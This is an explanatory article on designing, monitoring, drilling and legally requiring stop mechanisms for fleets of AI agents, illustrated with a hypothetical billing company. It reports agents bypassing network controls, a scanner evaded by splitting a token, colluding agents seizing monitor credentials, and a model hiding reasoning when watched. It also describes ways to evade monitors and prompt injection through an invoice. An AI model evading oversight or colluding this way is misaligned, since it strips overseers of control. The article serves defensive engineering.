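A clerk who has cleared 11 false alarms may clear the twelfth without reading it. Engineers whose jobs keep stopping may move them to a system with fewer controls. The security company Check Point warns that users can end up bypassing mechanisms that interrupt work too readily, according to the Finnish technology site ETN. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio worries about a switch "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". He is discussing the withdrawal of whole models that many businesses depend on, where a false stop does far more harm than it does in one billing session.

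Check Point and Illumio both sell security products, and neither supports its warning with measurements, but the risk is plausible, and worse given the arithmetic above. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a company has to accept a great many false stops, but it can make them tolerable by making them easy to recover from. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running models that reviews a whole session and can pause it and alert the user to examine it. If the clerk can see why the monitor paused the session and resume it with one click, a false alarm takes a few minutes to clear and no work is lost.

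The company should count how often staff clear each rule's alarms and adjust the thresholds at a regular review rather than during a shift, because a supervisor who can loosen a rule mid-shift will do so when the agents are busiest. Adjustments should need the same outside approval as before. Only the program behind the gate should hold the payment credential, so that any attempt to move work to an uncontrolled system fails.

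For now, more companies seem to lack a working shutdown mechanism than to have one that triggers too easily. In a Kiteworks survey cited by ITPro, 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an agent in real time. Kiteworks is a software company with products to sell, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

### Steering an agent instead of stopping it

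Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort. It distinguishes agents hijacked by an attacker from those that pursue their own tasks too eagerly, which it considers much more common. A hijacked agent needs an immediate, automatic stop because people cannot react fast enough. An overeager agent might delete files or fetch data it has no right to when blocked, but stopping it also ends its useful work, such as a half-finished customer request.

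Check Point proposes steering for overeager agents. A program compares each planned action with the original task, allows safe actions, and blocks dangerous ones while suggesting a safe alternative. ETN reports that in Check Point's own research experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no security mechanism. The experiments did not test a commercial product, and Check Point has an interest in the result.

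Steering can be used alongside the gate. If a billing agent requests a refund for the wrong payment, the gate can block the call, and the harness can send the agent a message identifying the payment the customer disputed. The block is enforced out-of-band, so it holds whatever the agent does next, and no harm is done if the agent ignores the message.

An operator often cannot tell an overeager agent from a hijacked one while it is acting, and an overeager agent can do just as much damage. ETN gives OpenAI's July agents as an example of excessive eagerness. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one of those agents from accessing the internet, but the agent then found a way around them through the package store.

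The threshold calculation can include steering as a third option. Suppose steering costs £10 each time and averts only half of the £200,000 loss, because some agents find another route. Steering is then better than doing nothing when the probability of trouble is above 0.01 per cent. Above about 2 per cent, ending the session for £2,000 is cheaper on average than steering, so stopping is still the better response to an alarm at 8.3 per cent. If steering averted nearly all of the loss, it would be better than stopping even at 8.3 per cent, so an operator needs to measure how often steered agents try again.

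The billing company could write this into its rules. After one refused call, the harness suggests an alternative and the session continues. If the agent then tries to get the same effect another way, such as by crediting the customer's account after the gate has refused a refund, the gate holds the session and calls a clerk. An attempt to cross a boundary immediately triggers a full stop, because if the harness waited for a second attempt to show that steering had failed, the agent might already be outside the boundary.

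## Connecting monitors to the stop

Most trigger conditions depend on a monitor, a program that watches the agents and reports to the gate or the stop controller. The billing fleet's gate can count refunds by itself, but it cannot detect a connection that bypasses it or recognise a message that one agent has left for another. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga said of CrowdStrike's kill switch in Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". The monitor has to signal the need to stop while stopping can still prevent harm.

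### Four places to look

Suppose an attacker hides text in an invoice telling agent 7 to e-mail a customer list to an outside mailbox. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the plan may appear there first. The gateway then receives the proposed e-mail, with its recipient and attachment, before anything has left the company. The network log shows only a normal connection to the mail service, because the agent is using an approved tool. After the e-mail is sent, it appears in the mail service's records.

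| Place | How early it warns | What it misses | How the agent can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Before the tool call | Actions the model takes without writing down its reasons | Directly, because the model writes the text |
| Proposed tool calls at the gateway | Before the effect | Routes that avoid the gateway; harm spread over several innocent-looking calls | Through the wording, size and order of its calls |
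| Identity and network logs | During or after the action | Harm done through approved tools and destinations | Little, unless it can edit the logs or disable the sensors |
| Effects in the target system | After the effect | Effects that nobody records | Little if another company keeps the records, though it can keep each effect small |

The gateway is the last of these places where a monitor can still prevent the effect, but a monitor there may judge each call separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to use a login token, which a scanner recognised and blocked. The agent then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could pass inspection, so a monitor has to consider where the whole sequence is leading.

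Matching calls against a list of suspicious patterns is also a poor way to time a stop. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors on 9,429 records of coding agents, built from 127 real security incidents. The 847 pattern rules it tested caught 86 per cent of the violations but timed their alarms no better than chance, because most alarms went off on harmless code before the violation began. A clerk would be right to clear such an alarm, but the violation would follow a few steps later. Monitors that interpreted what the agent was doing scored about four times as high on timing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing an action's target and purpose with what the agent has permission to do. For agent 7, the monitor would check whether the recipient is the customer whose complaint the agent is handling.

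Logs are most useful for catching an agent that has bypassed the gateway, but they can be late. At 20:15 on June 26, OpenAI's test agents obtained an administrator token for the company's package store. The port-sweep alert came the next day.

Records in the target system become available even later, but they are the hardest for an agent to falsify. The billing company can regularly compare the payment provider's ledger with the gate's list of released refunds. Any refund that appears only in the ledger bypassed the gate, and the comparison reveals it even if every other monitor missed it.

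### How far written reasoning can be trusted

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that read a model's reasoning, its actions, or both. In tests that gave the model no incentive to hide anything, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those that read only actions. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many kinds of severe, destructive behaviour, but subtler misconduct is harder to identify without the reasoning. For example, if a billing agent deliberately rejected valid complaints, its actions would look like honest mistakes.

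However, the reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one test, OpenAI told the models how to write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. Among passages of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent and Sol in 16.1 per cent.

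Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that, working this way, Astra has a 50% success rate on competition maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. The equivalent time for Sol is under 4 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

If later models continue this trend, OpenAI expects to have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors" with its current monitors. Most of its evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, so a plan that needs long reasoning should still be visible.

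In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote less of its reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all the attacks.

Suspicious reasoning should be enough to trigger a hold, but innocent-looking reasoning should never release a call that the gate would otherwise block. A model can make a request as simple as a refund without writing out its reasoning, so the gate has to judge the request by its contents.

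Whoever runs the model can also monitor its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites research in which detectors that monitored this activity predicted failures substantially earlier than was possible from the agent's observable behaviour. A company that rents its model usually has no access to this activity and depends on the provider to monitor it.

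### The time budget

The number of effects that occur before a stop depends on how fast the agents act and how long it takes to notice the problem, decide to stop, and get the stop to the place where it acts.

effects before the stop = rate × (detection + decision + propagation) + calls in flight

The calls in flight are those that have already passed the point where the stop acts. The billing fleet has about 13 calls beyond the gate. The table compares a stop that waits for a person's decision with an automatic hold at the gate that takes effect five seconds after the same alarm.

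| | A person decides | Automatic hold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Decision | 30 minutes | None |
| Propagation | 5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Writes at 400 a minute | 14,800 | About 830 |
| Calls in flight | 13 | 13 |
| Clerk's time to check them all, at 10 seconds each | About 41 hours | About 2 hours 20 minutes |

The automatic hold prevents about 94 per cent of the writes that would otherwise occur. Of those that remain, 800 happen before the alarm, so speeding up the hold would prevent almost no further writes. Halving the detection time would prevent another 400.

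Two minutes is optimistic compared with published systems. According to AINews, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents rates the severity of each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. If an interaction lasted an hour, harm in its first minute could go unrated for almost 90 minutes, and the billing fleet would make nearly 36,000 writes in that time. The monitors that flagged OpenAI's training run in September needed up to 15 minutes, long enough for the fleet to make 6,000 writes. Those delays may be acceptable for coding and research, where a person can often undo the damage, but they are far too long for payments.

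### Actions that need a check beforehand

Stopping after the alarm is enough only if the company can tolerate every effect that could occur within the time budget. The billing company's £10,000 limit equals 250 refunds of £40. With 13 calls in flight, a fault that turned every write into a refund would leave the company about 35 seconds to detect it, decide to stop and propagate the stop. If detection took two minutes, even an automatic hold would stop the refunds only after they had cost almost £34,000. The company therefore needs the refund limit at the gate, which counts each refund before releasing it.

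For some actions, even one effect is too many, and no later stop can be fast enough. The billing company should check these before they happen:

- sending customers' data outside the company
- deleting records that have no backup
- creating a credential, an account or another copy of an agent
- making any single payment larger than the loss the company can accept

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a test of an automatic stop against an attacker that knew the monitor's exact rule and could see how close the monitor was to raising an alarm. Connecting the monitor to automatic revocation reduced verified violations from 12 to 3.81 per run, averaged over 48 runs. That is a large improvement if each violation is a wrong refund, but nearly four per run is still serious if each is a leaked customer list.

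A fixed rule, a second model or a person can check an action before it runs. For example, a rule can require that an e-mail goes only to the address in the customer's record. OpenAI offers a mode for its coding agents in which another model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky calls or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on records of the July attack, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI ran those experiments after the attack, so they are weaker evidence than a trial on new attacks would be.

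Checking every call can slow the agents considerably. If a reviewing model took two seconds per call, each billing agent's cycle would lengthen from three seconds to five, and the fleet would slow from 400 writes a minute to 240. Reviewing only the refunds, of which there are three in a normal minute, would hardly slow it. Invoice corrections can go ahead without review because staff can fix a wrong one the same day.

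### A hold on weak evidence, a full stop on strong

When the gate holds agents' writes automatically, the supervisor's decision no longer counts against the time budget. The supervisor can take 30 minutes to investigate, and this only delays the writes. A hold of that length delays 600 writes for one agent and 12,000 for the whole fleet, so a weak alarm about one session should trigger a hold on only that session.

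A full stop takes much longer to undo, so it should require a person's decision or strong evidence, such as a successful connection to an unlisted address. Two alarms count as strong evidence only if they come from different kinds of observation, because two monitors that read the same reasoning may make the same mistake.

Operators can also give one monitor two thresholds. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) simulated a monitor that watches for coding agents repeating themselves. At a strict setting, it raised no false alarms on the test records but caught only 11.3 per cent of failures. An operator could let an alarm at that setting reset the agent automatically, and use a looser setting to trigger holds that a clerk reviews. The looser setting would catch more failures but raise some false alarms.

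OpenAI uses a similar sequence in Astra to block harmful cyber and biological content. Fast detectors monitor the model's internal activity, and the system pauses the text before it reaches the user if they find a worrying pattern. A separate check then determines whether to block the text or let it continue. Frequent false alarms from the fast detectors are acceptable because each one causes only a short pause.

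Acting on an accurate alarm may not help. *RESCUE* (2026) tested robot monitors in 15 combinations of monitor and test condition. The monitors passed 61 of 75 assessments based on the usual measures of detection and timing. But the tests could not establish in any of the 15 combinations that intervening on the alarms was better than never intervening. Changing what the alarm triggered sometimes improved the outcome. Robots differ from billing agents, but the billing company should still record whether each alarm was correct, what the hold prevented and what it delayed.

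A company that uses a provider's monitor needs to find out what that monitor can do. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour in Astra runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it acts. The billing company therefore cannot count it as a check beforehand. What happens after an alarm also depends on how the customer reaches the model:

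- In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the work continue.
- Through the API, the interface for customers' own software, the task stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), so a false alarm can leave a billing job half-finished.
- Some API requests carry no lasting identifier for the conversation. OpenAI can send the customer an alert about these but cannot pause the conversation automatically.
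- The monitor does not cover an older interface, Chat Completions, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

If the billing agents send requests without that identifier, the company has to connect OpenAI's alerts to its own gate. An alert should be able to impose a hold but not release one, so a forged alert can only delay work.

### What monitoring costs and what it misses

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed, though this varies substantially between workloads. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step, and pass possible problems to automated investigators that need more computing. At the same ratio, a company that spent £10,000 a month running its own models would pay about £2,000 more. Checking only consequential tool calls should cost less, because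 the monitor has far less to process.

Because of the cost, companies are tempted to monitor only the models they consider dangerous. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the model that escaped in July had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities. It is safer to choose which agents to monitor based on what their tools can affect, because the operator can list the tools but can only estimate the model's abilities.

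Few companies have published alarm rates for agents in real use. Ellis (2026) reports in the news article *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level in five months, across tens of millions of sessions. That is around seven alerts a day, which a small team could review. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, so the figures do not give a false-alarm rate. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks, but does not say how often.

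Experiments usually estimate false-alarm rates from small samples. The monitor tied to automatic revocation raised no alarms in 48 runs where the attacker was inactive. By a standard statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent. If the billing fleet ran 20 sessions an hour, that rate would produce more than one false alarm an hour.

Missed harm is harder to count than false alarms. Developers' own tests, including Anthropic's as reported by Axios, show that monitors miss some harmful behaviour. OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much its coding monitor misses in real use, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. To measure what its monitor misses, the billing company would have to plant harmful examples and count how many the monitor catches. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would not be enough, because if one session in 10,000 is harmful,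 a clerk could read thousands without finding any.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that operators combine automated detection with human review of severe alerts, and document how many false alarms and missed detections they will tolerate. Operators need both figures to decide whether a monitor is good enough to trigger a stop.

### When the monitor fails

The monitor and the stop should not share any part whose failure would disable both. Suppose each is down 1 per cent of the time. Both would be down at once for about 53 minutes a year if their failures were independent, but for about 88 hours a year if they ran on one server that caused every outage. With separate systems, staff can still press the stop while the monitor is down. If the stop controller is down, the monitor can still alert staff, who can telephone the payment provider while the fleet's leases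 run out.

Separation also matters when an agent attacks its controls. In the July attack, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors. OpenAI concluded afterwards that prevention, detection and mitigation each need several independent controls, and that designers should assume a model may attack those controls. The billing fleet's monitor should have permission to request a hold or a stop, but not to cancel one or change the gate. An agent that took over the monitor could then interrupt work or suppress alarms, but it could not restart anything.

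If the agent and the monitor use the same model, an instruction hidden in an invoice that misled the agent may also mislead the monitor when it reads the invoice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that monitors built from AI agents have the same reliability problems as the agents they supervise, while fixed rules cover few new kinds of failure. Using a different model for the monitor, along with the gate's fixed limits and the network logs, makes it less likely that one trick defeats all three.

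A person must also be able to trigger the stop by hand, because they may notice something that no monitor covers, and because automation can fail after a correct alarm, as it did at OpenAI in September. The signal from the manual stop button should reach the stop controller without passing through the monitor.

A monitor should send a result every few seconds, even when it finds no problem, because otherwise nobody can tell a broken monitor from one that has found nothing. The fleet could make up to 2,000 writes in the five minutes before the lost-monitoring rule holds all further writes, and only the gate's fixed limits would protect the company during that time. A company that can't accept that risk should shorten the interval.

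Regular results show that a monitor is running, but not that it is receiving all the data it should. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra, OpenAI's interface did not consistently supply summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80 per cent were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. A monitor that relied on those summaries could have kept reporting "no problem" without most of its evidence.

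The billing company's monitor should therefore report how many calls it examined, and the gate should compare that number with the calls it admitted. If the gate admitted 400 calls in a minute and the monitor examined 80, the other 320 went unexamined, and the gate should respond as if the monitor had stopped reporting. The company can also submit a fake refund every few minutes that should trigger an alarm, with the gate set never to release it. If no alarm follows, the monitor has failed, even if it is still sending results on time.

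## Testing the stop and restarting afterwards

Several teams own the parts of a stop mechanism and change them at different times. For example, if the billing company adopts a mailing service that accepts scheduled messages, the person who maintains the stop controller may not hear of it. The company then discovers in a drill or an emergency that scheduled messages can still go out after a stop.

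### A drill for the billing agents

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill for network operators that other companies can adapt. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update, and withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped, whether the credentials still work, and what the logs recorded, rather than accepting a green light on a dashboard as evidence that the agent stopped.

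The billing company's version should use the real harness, gate and stop controller, connected to the payment provider's test mode, a mailbox the company owns and a copy of the invoice database.

1. Write down the limits for a pass.
2. Compare the clocks of the controller and the outside services, and note any difference.
3. Start all 20 agents on invented complaints at 400 writes a minute, with the drill's number in every request.
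4. Set up one of the conditions in the table below.
5. Have a clerk press the fleet stop without warning the engineers, unless the condition calls for no press.
6. Keep watching until every scheduled job is past its time and every revoked credential should have stopped working.
7. Count the effects in the provider's ledger, the mailbox and the database, and try each old credential.

| Condition | How to create it | What should happen |
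|---|---|---|
| Writes in transit | Press while all 20 agents are writing | About 13 calls finish and no others start |
| Parallel calls | Use complaints that need a refund and an e-mail at once | The gate refuses both |
| Sub-agent | Have agent 7 delegate a disputed invoice | The gate refuses the sub-agent's calls and the controller ends it |
| Queued job | Schedule a late-payment notice for two minutes after the press | The notice never goes out |
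| Automatic restart | Leave the deployment program running | No replacement agent can write |
| Expired controller | Switch off the program that renews the leases, and press nothing | The gate refuses all writes within 30 seconds |
| Lost network | Cut the gate's link to the provider just after it releases a refund | The report lists the refund as unknown, and nothing sends it again |

Testing each condition separately makes the cause of a failure easier to find. Later drills should combine conditions, since several may occur together in an emergency.

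In some runs, a script should replace the model and keep requesting refunds by every available route after each refusal. A well-behaved model may give up at the first refusal and miss a gap in the gate that a more persistent agent would find.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what the company needs to know:

- **Time to the last effect:** the time from the press to the latest commit point in the outside records.
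- **Effects after confirmation:** the number of effects that reach their commit points after the controller reports that the stop is complete.
- **Agents not found:** the number of agents, sub-agents and copies that outside records show as active but the controller's list omits.
- **Harmless work interrupted:** the calls outside the intended scope that the stop blocked, and how long they waited.

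Effects that occur after the stop is confirmed are especially damaging because staff begin repairs once they see the confirmation and can miss a later refund in their count. The stop's effect on harmless work is also measured because a stop that shut down the whole company would do well on the other three measures.

This invented record shows a drill in which the clerk pressed stop at 14:00:00 and the controller reported a complete stop at 14:00:10. The lease test was a separate run.

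| Check | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the last effect | 10 seconds | 120 seconds, for one late-payment notice | Fail |
| Effects after confirmation | 0 | 1, the same notice | Fail |
| Agents not found | 0 | 1 sub-agent, although the gate refused its calls | Fail |
| Harmless work interrupted | No web-shop refunds blocked | None blocked | Pass |
| Old payment key stops working | 5 minutes | The provider's test log has a gap | Unverified |
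| Last write after the lease controller fails | 32 seconds | 29 seconds | Pass |

The drill fails overall because the mailing service sent a notice, which an agent had scheduled earlier, about two minutes after the press. The 13 calls in transit took effect within two seconds. If they took one second on average, the average for all 14 effects is 9.5 seconds, which is inside the limit. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, warns against using an average this way because it can hide an occasional delay that breaks a safety deadline.

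The article also treats missing evidence as a separate result, meaning that control is unverified. It puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to keep the system running. By that standard, the gap in the provider's log rules out a pass until someone repeats the check.

After fixing the faults, the company should repeat the whole drill, in case a repair has broken something else. Eurasia Review recommends a fresh assessment whenever the operator adds a model or tool, expands a permission or changes how agents delegate work.

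### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a stop fails with probability f each time someone uses it. The chance of n drills without a failure is then (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of f at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time. For 20 drills:

(1 − f)²⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A stop that has worked in all 20 drills could still fail in about one emergency in seven, based on the upper 95 per cent confidence limit. After five drills without a failure, that limit is 45 per cent. The company would need 59 such drills to bring it below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

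An automated drill every hour in the test environment would reach 299 drills in about twelve and a half days. These drills would test the software but not the clerk, who has to notice the fault and decide to press stop. Real incidents provide a few measurements of how people respond. Eurasia Review reports that the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. An hour may be acceptable in a research test, but it is far too long for the billing fleet.

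The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real emergencies. If none of the 299 drills included a scheduled notice, they would provide no evidence about scheduled notices. A fault that always occurs under a particular condition will appear in the first drill that includes that condition, so the company should vary the conditions before it repeats them. Repeating drills under the same conditions helps find intermittent faults, such as a revocation request that occasionally gets lost.

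### The stand-down drill

*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published by Homeland Security Newswire in November 2026, proposed a "stand-down drill". An organisation tells its agents to stand down, then checks that they have lost access to systems and stopped all activity. It should give agents no system access until they pass, and it must test them while they work as a team.

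The argument for testing agents together comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. This is good evidence that tests of single agents miss things that agents can do together, but weaker evidence about stopping them. The article reports no trial of the drill.

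A more direct reason to drill the whole team is that agents in the billing fleet share a queue. Suppose an operator stops agent 7 while it is handling an invoice with a hidden instruction to refund a fraudster. The harness returns the unfinished case to the queue, where agent 12 picks it up, reads the same invoice and issues the refund. A drill with agent 7 alone would have passed. The stop for one agent therefore has to hold its cases too, and a team drill shows whether it does.

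A team drill also tests the controller under a realistic load. A controller that easily stops one agent making 20 writes a minute may be slow when 20 agents are writing and the deployment program is trying to replace them all.

The article says organisations should be sure their agents "will obey an order to stop", but its test checks whether the agents have lost access. This is a better standard because it doesn't depend on obedience.

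### Sorting the calls after a real stop

Suppose the fleet ran with a fault for five minutes before a clerk stopped it. The gate released 2,000 writes in that time, and 13 of them were still in transit at that point. Staff have to compare the gate's list of releases with the provider's ledger and the other outside records, and put each write into one of four states.

| State | Evidence | Calls | What to do |
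|---|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The gate refused the request | 20 | Keep it blocked; a clerk decides whether the customer still needs it |
| Sent | The gate released it and the provider lists it as pending | 2 | Ask the provider to cancel it |
| Committed | An outside record shows the effect | 1,996 | Check it, and correct it if it is wrong |
| Unknown | The gate released it, but no outside record shows what happened | 2 | Do not repeat it; ask the provider to search for its key |

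The two calls whose outcomes are unknown may take the longest to settle. The provider can search for each request's idempotency key. If it finds no record, staff should send a new request only after the provider confirms that the original can no longer take effect.

Staff should first correct the mistakes whose harm is growing. For example, they should correct an invoice with the wrong bank details before a £40 overpayment, because other customers may be paying into the wrong account. Staff can't recall an e-mail, but they can send a correction.

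Reversing hundreds of refunds is a large batch of writes, and an error in the repair program could harm the same customers again. The program should have its own identity and refund limit, and it should go through the gate. A person should check its first 20 corrections before it continues. The stopped agents should not take part in the repair.

### Evidence, credentials and the cause

The stopping sequence has already locked the logs and copied the agents' memory. Investigators also need the model's version, the prompts, the tool settings and the documents the agents read, because a rented model may change or disappear before anyone reproduces the fault.

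The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its evidence, or could only say that it had found no sign of tampering. If the company computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each file and stores it elsewhere, it can later check whether the file has changed. The fingerprint cannot reveal changes made before it was computed, so a log that the agents could edit before then remains doubtful evidence.

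Responders should then remove any accounts and access that the agents created, because an agent that still has a way in could steal any new credentials. After that, the company should rotate its credentials, which means issuing new ones and disabling the old. The rotation has to cover the agents' own credentials and any others they could have read. SANS also asks how long it would take to rotate every credential, and when the organisation last did so "for real rather than on paper". A company can answer both questions by including the rotation in a drill.

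To find the cause, engineers can replay the saved cases in the test environment until the fault appears, apply a fix, and replay them again. Because a model's output varies, one clean replay is not enough to show that the fix worked. If the fault appeared in 30 per cent of replays before the fix, an ineffective fix would still produce ten clean replays in a row about 3 per cent of the time. If the fault appeared only once in 100 replays, engineers would need about 300 clean ones for similar confidence.

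The explanation should cover both what the agents were trying to do and the weakness they used. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, it had repaired the weakness but did not yet know that training had rewarded the behaviour that led the agents to use it. If the billing company cannot find the cause, it can let the agents draft replies for clerks to send, but it should not give them write access.

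### Restarting in stages

Access to Anthropic's two withdrawn models returned in stages, ending with the worldwide return of Fable 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic first trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the government's order. He calls this process a reopening conditioned on evidence, which existing rules on stopping AI barely address.

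Before the billing fleet's first stage, staff should have resolved every unknown call, confirmed that the old credentials fail, and passed a full drill with the fix in place. The company could then use these stages:

| Stage | What the agents may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | All 20 read and draft; clerks send | One working day without the fault |
| One agent | One agent writes; a clerk checks every write | 300 writes, none wrong |
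| Five agents | Five agents write under a reduced refund limit; clerks check every write | 3,000 writes, none wrong |
| Fleet | All 20 write under normal limits | Extra sampling ends after a week without the fault |

These numbers come from the same arithmetic as for drills. After 300 correct writes, the error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean four wrong writes a minute across the whole fleet. After 3,000 correct writes, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent, or 24 wrong writes an hour. A clerk who takes ten seconds to check each write needs 50 minutes for 300 and more than eight hours for 3,000. A company whose writes are hard to reverse should accept the longer wait or keep the agents limited to drafts.

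If an agent makes even one incorrect write during the restart, the fleet should go back one stage. A clerk should review the requests that the gate refused during the stop before any are retried, since some customers will have received their refund another way.

At least three people should sign off on the restart, each on something they know about. An engineer confirms that the fix removes the fault, and someone in finance confirms that the gate's list matches the ledger. The final approval should come from a person who did not build the fix and whose department loses nothing while the agents are stopped. If any of them refuses, the agents stay stopped. Gulf News advises companies to decide before an incident who may approve a restart, which also gives them time to name deputies.

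### What recorded incidents lacked

Of the 1,213 incidents in Perez's data, 241 involved stopping a harmful AI system. Companies, infrastructure providers, courts or public authorities stopped the system in 209 of these, and a technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in the other 32.

Perez examined what had been missing in the other 972 cases. In 340, a stop was available and someone could have used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but absent, because 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. Among agentic systems, technical gaps were more common than legal ones, with 30 technical and five legal.

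The figure for agentic systems is less relevant to tool-using agents than it appears, because only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Six cases are too few to establish what operators of tool-using agents usually lack.

The classification of the incidents adds further uncertainty. The two language models that did it, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez has no agreement figure for the division into legal and technical gaps. When he re-examined 24 cases on which the models agreed, mostly harder ones, he reclassified five. The database also under-records successful stops, because few people report a harm that somebody prevented.

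### What the law requires in December 2026

Perez surveyed forty instruments, of which seven have binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and the older Korean act provide for stopping a system in operation. None of the forty gives complete rules on how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

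Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for building in the stop and the safe state. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can operate the stop itself. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys.

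The US Congress has passed no law on stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require operators to maintain the ability to stop or shut down any system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. After an incident covered by the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

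Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that each company would carry out the order with its own controls rather than through one national switch, starting with milder measures where those were enough. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had complied, and officials could audit the result. This partly answers an objection in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, where a security executive compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally. Perez's criticism still applies, since the bill does not specify the sequence in which a company should apply the measures.

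The bill might also not cover an incident like the one that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside users. The Hugging Face breach began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

Related bills take different approaches:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
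- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US standards institute, NIST, write guidance on finding and controlling agents. ITPro dates its introduction to 15 September.
- An AI Emergency Button Act reached the House on 24 September, eight days after the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name.

Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that President Trump promised before the election to veto their legislation. She also describes AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

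Gulf News reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order asks experts to recommend measures, including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. These recommendations would not oblige any company to build a shutoff. California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but Perez notes that it gives nobody the authority to interrupt a model.

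TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* reports that the UK government rejected a kill-switch amendment to its cyber security bill, arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off. The Australian Government requires its agencies to shut down individual agents securely when they retire an agentic system.

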